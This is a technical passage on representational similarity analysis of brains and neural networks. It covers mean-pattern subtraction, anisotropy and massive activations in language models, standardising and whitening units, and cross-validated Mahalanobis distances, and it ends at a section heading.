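Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, demonstrated the problem by simulating the responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses. They simulated two halves of data, like the odd and even runs of a brain scan. Face patterns correlated at about 0.7 between halves, and all other pairs at about 0.3. They then subtracted the mean pattern separately in each half. Within a half, the correlation between faces and houses fell from 0.3 to −1. Between halves, houses now appeared exactly as reproducible as faces, because the house pattern in each half had become the negative of the face pattern.

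The conclusion that the voxels distinguish faces from houses still holds, but Garrido and colleagues warn against reading the negative correlations as opposed patterns of brain activity. They also dispute the usual reason for subtracting the mean pattern, which is that it removes a response common to all conditions. The mean pattern also contains part of what is specific to each condition, so it is a poor estimate of the common response. They advise working with the original data in most cases, except possibly when the covariance between all conditions is extremely high.

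The forced correlations weaken with more inputs but don't disappear. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that if K patterns have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1). Centred patterns sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the K squared lengths plus twice the dot product of each pair, so the dot products must cancel the squared lengths.

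For fifty photographs, the average cosine distance would then be 50/49, or about 1.02, in any layer of any network. An average cosine near −1/(K − 1) had served as evidence that language models space their categories evenly, and Abrahao withdraws an earlier claim of that kind. The spread of the cosines around their average can still be informative.

Simulations from 2017 showed that subtracting the mean pattern can make two different coding schemes almost indistinguishable. The simulated brain area responded to five gratings (striped images) at different tilts. In one scheme, the directions of the activation patterns followed the tilts, in steps of 11.25 degrees. In the other, gratings tilted equally far to the left and right produced patterns with the same direction. The contrast of each grating set the length of its pattern. In the comparison with the largest change, the ranks of the correlation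 distances under the two schemes shared only 7% of their variance (r² = 0.07) before subtraction and 96% after it.

Such a large change is possible because, once the origin moves, a pattern's direction depends partly on its original length. A pattern and its double have a correlation distance of 0, but subtracting the mean of the two puts them on opposite sides of the new origin, at a distance of 2. If a researcher chose correlation distance to ignore contrast, subtracting the mean would make the distance depend on contrast again.

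A further simulation subtracted each channel's average over time, as researchers do when they z-score a recording. If the experiment had no pauses between gratings, this was equivalent to subtracting the mean pattern. As the pauses grew longer, the average approached the resting level of zero and the distortion faded. From the same underlying responses, a researcher would have concluded that the area treats left and right tilts alike if there were no pauses, but that it treats them differently if pauses took up half the experiment. A network has no resting periods, but z-scoring its units over a set of images similarly makes the result depend on which images are in the set.

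### A case for subtracting the mean pattern

These results concern brain recordings with a meaningful resting level. Mehrer and colleagues had a reason to subtract the mean pattern in their ten image networks. Rectified linear units never have negative activations, so all the patterns lie in one corner of the activation space and their mean is well away from zero. Two networks could arrange the same images in the same way around different axes and classify them equally well, yet have different cosine and correlation distances.

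The patterns (5, 1) and (1, 5) across two units have a cosine distance of 0.62. If we rotate the pair by 90 degrees around its midpoint, (3, 3), we get (5, 5) and (1, 1), whose cosine distance is 0. All the activations are still positive, and the Euclidean distance is 5.66 both times. If we subtract the midpoint from each pattern, the cosine distance is 2 both before and after the rotation.

The remedy only partly works for correlation distance. Subtracting the mean across units removes each pattern's component along the diagonal, the direction in which all units are equally active. The units fix that direction, so rotating the cloud of patterns changes which component is removed, wherever the origin is.

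Mehrer and colleagues found that subtracting the mean pattern slightly raised the agreement between their ten networks, and they suggest that this step could be useful when comparing several networks, or a network with a brain. The gain was small, which implies that the offset explains little of the disagreement they had found. Every network saw the same balanced set of images, so the choice of images could not have favoured one network over another, but the distances within each matrix still depend on that set.

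### Why subtracting the across-unit mean can help with voxels

Voxels exaggerate differences in overall activity, and Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte showed that subtracting the across-voxel mean can undo this exaggeration. Their result follows from a short calculation.

Let δ be the difference between the true responses of N neurons to two inputs, and let δ̄ be its average over the neurons. Each of M voxels records a weighted sum of the neurons. The weights are independent draws from one distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared distance between the two voxel patterns is then

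M(σ²‖δ‖² + μ²N²δ̄²)

The first term is proportional to the true squared distance, ‖δ‖². The second reflects only the difference in average activity and grows with the square of the number of neurons. If each voxel includes each of 1,000 neurons with probability 1/2, μ² and σ² are both 1/4. A difference of +1 in every neuron then produces an expected squared distance 1,001 times as large as a difference of +1 in half the neurons and −1 in the other half, although the true distances are equal.

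The second term comes from the average weight μ, which adds the same amount to every voxel on average. Subtracting the across-voxel mean from each pattern removes it, and the expected squared distance becomes

(M − 1)σ²‖δ‖²

This is proportional to the true squared distance, including the part due to average activity. The subtraction doesn't remove that part because each voxel has its own random weights, so a change in all the neurons still affects some voxels more than others.

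Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte checked the result by simulating 1,024 neurons and 100 inputs. Distances between raw voxel patterns correlated poorly with the true distances, however many voxels they used. After the subtraction, 50 voxels were enough for a high correlation. Also dividing each pattern by its standard deviation, as correlation distance does, made the match worse.

The derivation assumes that each voxel samples neurons at random, which is often untrue in real brains. In primary visual cortex, neurons with similar preferred orientations sit together in small columns, while the position of an object in view maps onto the cortex at a much larger scale. Pooling therefore removes more information about orientation than about position, and subtracting one number from each pattern cannot correct this difference.

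When all of a network's units are recorded, the squared Euclidean distance is already the true distance, ‖δ‖², and subtracting the across-unit mean removes part of it, pδ̄². When the simulation recorded a random sample of single neurons instead of voxels, the subtraction slightly reduced accuracy. In a network, the subtraction removes more when the inputs differ more in overall activity, and a researcher can calculate the amount from the two terms of the Euclidean formula.

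This also matters for comparisons between networks and brains that apply the same formula to both. Under the assumptions of the derivation, subtracting the mean from the voxels makes their distances match the neurons' full distances, so the appropriate network matrix would use Euclidean distances with the across-unit mean left in. In the simulation, subtracting the mean from the neurons as well as the voxels lowered the agreement between them.

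### The shared offset in language models

Language models have such large offsets that almost any two activation patterns have a high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled words at random from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their patterns. If the patterns pointed equally in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy.

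The average cosine between random patterns is also high in newer models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured averages of 0.86 to 0.99 in 21 models, at the layers where the models' representations of different languages overlapped most.

A high average cosine and a large offset are nearly the same thing. If all patterns have length 1, the squared length of the mean pattern equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each pattern paired with itself. If lengths vary only moderately, the length of the mean pattern divided by the average pattern length, then squared, should roughly equal the average cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both quantities for three models trained on computer code,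 and the two agree closely.

| Model | Length of mean pattern ÷ average length | The same, squared | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

Each range covers the layers of one model. Even in the layer with the smallest offset, most of the average pattern's squared length comes from the component common to all inputs.

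One cause may be the way models are trained. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) studied this effect in the embedding table in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. In plain gradient descent, the output layer's updates to all the token embeddings sum to zero, so the mean embedding stays where it started. Adam, the optimiser most often used for language models, gives rare tokens relatively larger steps, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean drifts away from the origin.

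They changed Adam so that all tokens share one step size, and trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with both versions. With the change, the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the average embedding length fell from 0.63–0.82 to 0.01–0.03. The correlation between the embeddings' cosines and benchmark ratings of word similarity rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. Prediction error stayed about the same or improved slightly, so predicting text did not require the offset.

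This explanation covers the embedding table and may not account for later layers. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds a cause in attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens.

### Effects of the offset on a dissimilarity matrix

A large offset makes all cosine distances small, but RSA usually ignores the overall scale of a matrix. What matters more is that the offset changes what cosine distance measures. If m is an offset much longer than the differences between patterns, then

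1 − cos θ ≈ ‖(x − y)⊥‖² / (2‖m‖²)

where (x − y)⊥ is the part of the difference at right angles to m. Cosine distance has become a rescaled squared Euclidean distance that leaves out one direction. In the example of a and b, the part at right angles has a squared length of 2 and the offset a squared length of 200, which gives 2/400 = 0.005, as in the table.

In the previous section's example of cats and trucks, cosine distance grouped the clear cat (10, 0) with the faint cat (1, 0), while Euclidean distance put the faint cat closest to the faint truck. Adding a third unit whose activation is 100 for every photograph makes the cosine distance 0.0040 between the two cats and only 0.0001 between the faint cat and the faint truck. Cosine distance now ranks all the pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance, so a researcher who chose it to discard differences in strength would still be measuring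 them.

Some researchers correct for the offset by subtracting a baseline from the cosines themselves. Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's average cosine between random words. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words are on average. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction because several Qwen models have baselines above 0.90.

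Subtracting the average cosine from every cosine in a matrix makes average levels comparable between layers and models. But it doesn't change the matrix's correlation with any other matrix, so it can't correct an RSA. Subtracting the mean pattern from the activations can, because it changes the cosines by different amounts.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre the patterns before computing any of their metrics, partly because of such common directions and partly because a few dimensions can dominate a similarity. The benefit of centring varies. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) used cosines to compare language models with human judgements of how similar terms are, and centring each layer improved the match in most models, but only slightly.

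Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's nearest neighbours, by cosine, come from other languages. Removing the offset by centring changed this score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.003. They also suggest that the shared direction inflates CKA. A constant offset can't do that, because CKA removes the mean pattern, but a few directions with very large variance could.

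When centring improves the correlation over a whole matrix, the improvement can come entirely from pairs that are irrelevant to the question. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's distances between 169 demographic groups with survey data. The groups were of several types, such as combinations of age and political party. Centring raised the correlation with the survey from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of groups, but lowered it within each of the three types tested, in one from 0.455 to 0.375. The relevant comparisons were between groups of the same type, so the study kept the original patterns.

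The analyst must also choose which inputs to average over. Diera and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the code samples when they compared programming languages, and the mean of both the code and the English problem descriptions when they compared code with English. Each choice suits its comparison, but the same Python program has a different centred pattern in each. Taking the mean from a large, separate collection of code and text would give the program one centred pattern for both comparisons, but the angles would then depend on the make-up of that collection.

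## Dominant dimensions: when a few directions decide the result

Subtracting the mean pattern centers a layer's cloud of activation patterns at the origin but doesn't change the cloud's shape. The cloud is often far longer in one or a few directions than in the others. Distances between patterns then mostly reflect their positions along these dominant dimensions, even when the RDM is computed from hundreds of units.

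### How squared distance divides among directions

Take two inputs at random and call their patterns x and y. If unit k has variance vₖ over the inputs, the difference xₖ − yₖ has a mean of zero and a variance of 2vₖ, because the variances of two independent draws add. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences, so its expected value is

E‖x − y‖² = 2(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₚ)

Rotating the space leaves the distance unchanged, so the same formula holds along any set of perpendicular axes. The most informative axes are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the patterns vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. If λₖ is the variance along component k, that component supplies this share of the expected squared distance:

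λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units. One has a variance of 99, and each of the others has a variance of 1. The variances add up to 198, and the expected squared Euclidean distance between the responses to two independently drawn inputs is twice that, or 396. The high-variance unit contributes 198, half of the total. If we divide each unit's response by its standard deviation, every variance becomes 1 and the expected squared distance falls to 200, of which the same unit contributes 2, or 1%.

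A share of one half still understates the unit's influence on RSA. The correlation between two RDMs depends on how the distances vary from pair to pair, and the dominant unit contributes an even larger share of that variation. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a unit of variance v adds a term with variance 8v² to the squared distance. This variance is 78,408 for the dominant unit and 792 for the other 99 combined. The dominant unit therefore accounts for 99% of the variation among squared distances, and an RDM computed from it alone would correlate at about 0.995 with the RDM of the whole layer. After standardisation, its share of the variation is also 1%.

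### Why cosine and correlation distance do not help

Cosine and correlation distance also divide by a measure of size, but they divide each pattern, a row of the activation matrix X, by its own length. This does not equalise variances across units, which are the columns of X. A unit that is ten times as variable as its neighbours remains ten times as variable after the division.

Suppose every unit in the 100-unit layer has a mean of zero, and the dominant unit responds to two inputs with its typical magnitude, 9.95. The squared length of each pattern is then about 198, with 99 from the dominant unit and about 99 from the other units combined. If the dominant unit has the same sign for both inputs, it adds 99 to their dot product and the cosine distance is about 0.5. If the signs differ, the distance is about 1.5. The other 99 units together typically shift these values by only 0.05. Subtracting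 the across-unit mean changes little because one unit in a hundred has little effect on the average.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 language models, using seven datasets of human-labelled sentence pairs. Cosine and correlation performed almost identically, with rank correlations with the labels that never differed by more than 0.0002, even in models with strongly dominant units. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine in those models.

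### Rogue dimensions in language models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the high cosine similarity in language models to "rogue dimensions", single units with means far from zero and unusually high variance. They studied four models with 768 units per layer. A cosine is a sum with one term per unit, so they averaged each unit's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They deleted the units with the largest averages, recomputed the cosines, and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²).

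| Model and layer | Share of average cosine from the top unit | r² after deleting one unit | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In BERT, deleting one unit of 768 almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. The average cosine and its variation across pairs need separate checks. In GPT-2, one unit supplies three quarters of the average, but removing it leaves most of the variation intact, so its contribution must be nearly constant across pairs. The variation comes largely from two other units. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. In older word embeddings that assign one pattern to each word, no unit supplied more than about 10% of the average cosine.

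The rogue units responded mainly to full stops and to the first token in the input. An RDM of words in context could therefore reflect punctuation and position more than meaning.

Newer models differ in how much of their variance lies in a single unit. Parupudi measured the share of total variance in each model's most variable unit and found that it exceeded 1% in nine of the 19 models and was 41% in GPT-2. Those nine were mostly plain language models, while most models trained to compare sentences spread their variance more evenly. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) also reports rogue dimensions in every layer after the input of a speech model.

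### Massive activations

Massive activations are a more extreme case, in which a few units take enormous values on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary outlier features, which affect a unit across tokens more generally. Commonly, a value counts as massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same pattern.

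*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 met this criterion. The peak was 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, where the median magnitude in the same pattern was about 12, and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, where the median was about 31. Three of the four exceptions were Qwen3.5 models, with peaks below 1,000. Massive activations are still common, but a researcher can't assume that a new model has them.

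The effect of massive activations on an RDM depends on which tokens the researcher analyses. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that these activations occur on first tokens and delimiters such as full stops, in nearly fixed proportions across units. In the seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In a set of first tokens, the activations therefore form a shared offset, which affects cosine distance but not Euclidean distance. In a set that mixes first tokens with later ones, they make a Euclidean RDM reflect position, much as they would for the pooled tokens that Aparin and Gaintseva measured.

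Averaging activations over tokens can produce an RDM that mainly encodes prompt length. Suppose one unit has the value 10,000 on the first token of every prompt and about zero elsewhere. Its average is 1,000 for a prompt of ten tokens and 500 for a prompt of twenty, so this unit alone contributes a Euclidean distance of 500 between the two prompts. If 4,000 other units each differ by 1 between the prompts, together they contribute a distance of only 63.

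Token choice may also explain an apparent contradiction between studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that only one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that hundreds were needed in Llama-3-8B. The largest activation in Llama-3-8B was only 30 to 40. Sun and colleagues, however, found massive activations in the same model. Llama 3 normally places a special marker before the text, and the massive activation probably occurs at this marker, so an analysis of the words alone would miss it.

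A dominant direction can also make an analysis look much more complete than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which approximate activation patterns as sums of a few learned directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the content variance, the part not due to massive activations. If all the unexplained variance was content, content made up only about 0.12% of the total variance and would contribute the same share of the expected squared distance in a Euclidean RDM of those patterns.

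### Standardising, removing and whitening

The simplest remedy is to standardise (z-score) each unit before computing the distances, as the study of audio models did. Each of the p units then contributes 1/p of the expected squared distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words. They averaged each word's pattern over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the models' cosines with the ratings. Standardising improved agreement in nearly every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had found that agreement collapsed in the last layers, apparently because these layers lost general information about word meaning. After standardising, the later layers did about as well as the middle ones, so they had not lost this information.

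Standardising risks making almost inactive units as influential as any other. Suppose a unit is zero for 49 photographs and has some positive value c for the fiftieth. After standardising, its value is 7 for that photograph and −1/7 for the rest, whether c was 100 or 0.01. The unit therefore adds 51 to the squared distance between the fiftieth photograph and each of the others, while a unit contributes about 2 on average. If c is 0.01, the next layer may hardly respond to it. A unit that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the researcher must drop it.

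Standardising also leaves correlations between units unchanged. If 50 of 100 units carry the same signal and all 100 already have a variance of 1, standardising changes no distances, and that one signal still accounts for half the expected squared distance.

A researcher can instead remove the dominant directions, whether or not they line up with single units. The researcher subtracts the mean pattern, finds the principal components, and deletes each pattern's coordinates along the first few. Parupudi tried this on the nine models with dominant units. The average rank correlation between cosines and human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.364 with one component removed and to 0.417 with ten removed.

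When Parupudi removed the top ten components, the best alternative measure lost 87% of its advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions as a control had little effect on that advantage. In the ten models with more evenly spread variance, removing the top ten components lowered agreement by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. Deletion removes each chosen component entirely, and the result depends on how many the researcher picks. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2.

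Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them equal variance. Write the covariance matrix of the activations as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ contains their variances. Whitening subtracts the mean pattern m, rotates each pattern onto the components, and divides every coordinate by its standard deviation:

z = (x − m) U Λ^(−1/2)

The squared distance between two whitened patterns is (x − y) C⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance in which C is the covariance of the activations rather than of the noise, so it gives directions less weight merely because the inputs differ a lot along them.

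With few inputs, whitening can make all pairwise distances equal. In a layer of 512 units, fifty photographs produce patterns that vary in at most 49 directions. If we estimate C from these patterns and whiten along all 49, every pair of photographs ends up √98 (about 9.90) apart. Three points with equal variance in every direction of a plane must form an equilateral triangle, and fifty points with equal variance in every direction of a 49-dimensional space must likewise be equally far apart. The RDM is therefore the same for any layer of any network. To avoid this, a researcher can estimate C from thousands of other inputs, or add a constant to every variance in Λ so that whitening stretches the lowest-variance directions less.

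Another option is to replace each pattern's activations by their ranks across units before correlating two patterns. A huge activation then counts only as the highest rank. Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranking improved agreement with human ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardising did. In Parupudi's nine affected models, ranking beat cosine by 0.053 on average. Ranking the dissimilarities afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because a dominant unit has already determined most of their order.

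### Simple features and complex features

Rogue dimensions and massive activations have little to do with an input's content. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar imbalance between features that are equally necessary for a network's task. They trained a small network to give two answers about a list of 32 binary values. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and a single linear step computed each answer from the last hidden layer. In that layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

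The expected squared distance splits in the same ratio, ten to one, but the variation among squared distances, which determines the correlation between RDMs, splits about a hundred to one.

Similarity analysis therefore understated the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on different pairs of features and compared them using Euclidean RDMs. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues add that a network trained on both kinds of feature looks very similar to one trained only on the easy kind and very different from one trained only on the hard kind.

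Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, so its variance can spread over more directions, and differently in each network. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

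The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. In residual networks (image networks whose layers add their output to their input), an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout also ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for complexity with a fixed formula.

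Standardising units is unlikely to solve this problem, because most units in the small network responded to the easy feature, including many that also carried the hard one. Whitening would equalise the two features but greatly amplify everything else. The network's two answers depend on only two directions in its last hidden layer. If that layer had 100 units, whitening would give those two directions 2% of the expected squared distance, so the RDM would mostly reflect directions that have no effect on the answers. Lampinen and colleagues object to ignoring variance altogether for the same reason, since many of a layer's components are noise.

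### Is high variance a sign of importance?

Dominant dimensions arguably should decide the result, because the network itself mostly responds to them. If the next layer multiplies its input by weights of similar size, a direction with more variance causes more variation in the output. Some recent results support this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared about 1,000 directions in a language model and found that, in the middle layers, small changes along low-variance directions tended to shrink more than changes along high-variance ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fel and colleagues in which simpler features mattered more to the decisions of image networks.

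*Less is MoE* (2026) ranked units in Qwen1.5-MoE by Fisher score, which estimates how strongly a model's error depends on a unit. The top twelve units were all extreme activation outliers. This overlap is partly a result of how the score is calculated, because it tends to grow with the square of the activation.

A direction's effect on the next layer depends on the weights as well as its variance. If the next layer has weight matrix W, a direction v of unit length with variance λ contributes λ‖Wv‖² to the variance of that layer's output. In the 100-unit layer, if the weights on the dominant unit are a tenth as large as those on the others, it contributes 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, about the same as any other unit. In the small network, larger weights similarly compensate for the hard feature's low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer by shifting the patterns along the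 hard feature's direction, and this took a much smaller shift than it did for the easy feature.

Large language models appear to give low weights to some of their dominant units. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. Attention and feed-forward layers kept adding to the units with massive activations but had unusually small weights for reading them. In the layer where the effect was strongest, these units' squared weights were typically 28–43% of the average in the matrix that extracts a token's content for attention. The units' activations were still larger than average after normalisation, so small weights alone do not prove that their total effect is small.

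Timkey and van Schijndel ran a more direct test by setting single units to zero. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Across the models, dominant units often affected predictions more than ordinary units did, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

Keeping only the high-variance directions severely damages language models. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), eight directions held about 95% of the variance in GPT-2, but keeping only those raised its perplexity to 3,441. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that keeping only 32 directions, which held 99% of the final layer's variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Models up to Qwen2.5-7B needed 70–90% of their dimensions to work almost normally. These tests show that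 low-variance directions are necessary, but not that high-variance ones are unimportant. Changes along GPT-2's eight highest-variance directions moved its output only a fifth as much as changes along random ones, which is stronger evidence that the high-variance directions are unimportant.

The size of massive activations also depends on design choices that barely affect performance. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The standard version had a peak activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Changing where the model normalises its patterns reduced the peak to between 92 and 520, with a perplexity of 9.8 to 10.0. Turning off weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised the peak to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that using a different optimiser prevented the usual outliers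 in a model trained on a trillion tokens.

Massive activations may still have a function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also cites evidence that removing them can make a model worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models rebuilt the outliers inside it. But having a function doesn't justify giving them a large weight in an RDM. Massive activations are nearly the same for every text, and Sun and colleagues compare them to built-in parameters of the model. A model may need them to work even though they carry almost no information about which text it is processing.

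## Noise and the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance

Brain recordings also vary for reasons unrelated to the input. If a person sees the same photograph twice, the two recorded patterns differ, and this measurement noise makes patterns look farther apart than they are. The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance (crossnobis) gives noisy directions less weight and multiplies independent measurements so that the remaining noise averages out. Both operations need repeated measurements that differ from one another, which a trained network usually doesn't provide.

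### How noise inflates a distance

Let u and v be the true patterns for two conditions, and let x and y be the recorded ones. Assume that the noise has a mean of zero and a variance of σ² in each of p units, and that it is independent across units and recordings. The noise in the difference x − y then has a variance of 2σ² in every unit. Squaring removes its sign, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel:

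E‖x − y‖² = ‖u − v‖² + 2pσ²

For 100 units with a noise variance of 1, two conditions with identical true patterns have an expected squared distance of 200. If the noise is normally distributed, single estimates have a standard deviation of about 28, so values near zero almost never occur. The inflation also distorts ratios. True squared distances of 10 and 20 have expected measured values of 210 and 220, so a distance twice as large looks only 5% larger.

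If the noise is the same for every condition, all squared distances rise by the same amount on average, which doesn't change the correlation between two RDMs. But Schütt and colleagues warn that unequal or correlated noise adds false structure to the matrix. Suppose one condition in the example has a noise variance of 2, perhaps because the researcher showed it less often. Its squared distance from every other condition rises by 300, while all other squared distances rise by 200, so it looks like an outlier. If two conditions always appear close together in time and their noise correlates at 0.5, their squared distance rises by only 100, and they look like a cluster.

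Noise pulls correlation distance towards 1, raising distances below 1 and lowering those above it. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true pattern across units, the expected correlation is about half the true one, so a true distance of 0.2 becomes about 0.6 and one of 1.8 becomes about 1.4.

### Multiplying two independent measurements

A squared distance is the difference between two patterns multiplied by itself, unit by unit, and summed. Cross-validation instead multiplies the difference from one measurement by the difference from another. Let δ = u − v be the true difference, and let δ + ε₁ and δ + ε₂ be two measurements of it with independent noise. Then

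E[(δ + ε₁) · (δ + ε₂)] = ‖δ‖² + δ · E[ε₂] + E[ε₁] · δ + E[ε₁ · ε₂] = ‖δ‖²

The two middle terms average to zero because the noise does. The last term also averages to zero because the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in the other, so their positive and negative products cancel. In an ordinary distance, the last term is ε · ε, which can't be negative.

*Estimating representational dissimilarity measures* (Walther, 2014) gives a small example with two voxels and two scanner runs. Condition A produces (0.8, 0.5) in run 1 and (0.7, 0.6) in run 2, and condition B produces (0.3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4). The differences between A and B are (0.5, −0.1) in run 1 and (0.2, 0.2) in run 2. Their inner product is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, while the squared distance within run 1 is 0.26. The second voxel contributes a negative amount because its difference changed sign between runs, as noise would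 cause it to.

A negative total is possible for the same reason. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that when the true distance is zero, the estimates spread symmetrically around zero. About half of them are therefore negative. Replacing the negative estimates with zeros would bring back some of the bias. In the 100-unit example with two measurements, it would raise the average estimate from 0 to about 8.

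The cross-validated estimates average zero when the true distance is zero, so their ratios are meaningful. If the estimates for one pair of conditions average 20 over many people and those for another pair average 10, the first pair's squared distance is about twice as large. This requires averaging the estimates before dividing, because the ratio of two single noisy estimates can take almost any value.

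Cross-validation removes the bias but makes the estimates vary more. The table shows the estimated squared distance between two conditions with identical true patterns, for 100 units with a noise variance of 1. The ordinary distance uses the average of all the measurements, and the cross-validated one uses every pair of different measurements.

| Measurements per condition | Ordinary distance: mean (standard deviation) | Cross-validated distance: mean (standard deviation) |
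|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 (14.1) | 0 (20.0) |
| 4 | 50 (7.1) | 0 (8.2) |
| 10 | 20 (2.8) | 0 (3.0) |

Cross-validation makes the estimate 41% more variable with two measurements, but only 5% more variable with ten. Schütt and colleagues recommend more repetitions for studies that cross-validate.

### The algorithm

Crossnobis adds noise weighting to this product. The usual procedure for a brain scan has six steps.

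1. Estimate each condition's pattern separately in every run.
2. Take the residuals, the part of the recording that the fitted responses do not explain, and compute their covariance matrix S. With T time points in a residual matrix R, S = RᵀR / T.
3. Shrink S towards a simpler matrix, such as its own diagonal: Σ = (1 − λ)S + λ diag(S), with λ between 0 and 1.
4. Whiten the patterns by multiplying each one by Σ^(−1/2), so that the noise has equal variance in all directions.
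5. For each pair of conditions, multiply the whitened difference from one run by the whitened difference from another.
6. Average the products over all pairs of different runs.

For M runs, with xₘ and yₘ as the unwhitened patterns in run m, the result is

d̂ = [1 / (M(M − 1))] Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (xₘ − yₘ) Σ⁻¹ (xₙ − yₙ)ᵀ

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the shrunken covariance matrix and the other two sigmas are sums over runs.

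Shrinkage is necessary because there are often more voxels than time points. A run of 94 scans, for example, can't determine the covariance of 500 voxels, and the raw matrix has no inverse. Software can estimate a suitable λ from the data. The cross-validated estimate is unbiased for the distance defined by the shrunken matrix, which may differ from the true Mahalanobis distance. With any fixed matrix, though, the estimated distance between identical true patterns still averages zero.

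Whitening can change which differences look large. Suppose two voxels each have a noise variance of 1 and their noise has a correlation of 0.8, so it usually shifts both in the same direction. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean length of 2, but after whitening their squared lengths are about 1.1 and 10. Noise rarely shifts the two voxels in opposite directions, so a difference with opposite signs is much stronger evidence that the conditions differ.

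Walther's slides describe several ways to divide four runs. The researcher can multiply each run by the average of the other three, multiply the average of two runs by the average of the other two in all three possible splits, or multiply every pair of runs. With the same covariance matrix throughout, these all give exactly the same number, because each weights the six pairs of runs equally. It matters more that the data being multiplied come from different runs. Noise within a run is correlated over time, so two halves of the same run are not independent measurements, and multiplying them would leave some of the bias.

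### The link to a linear classifier

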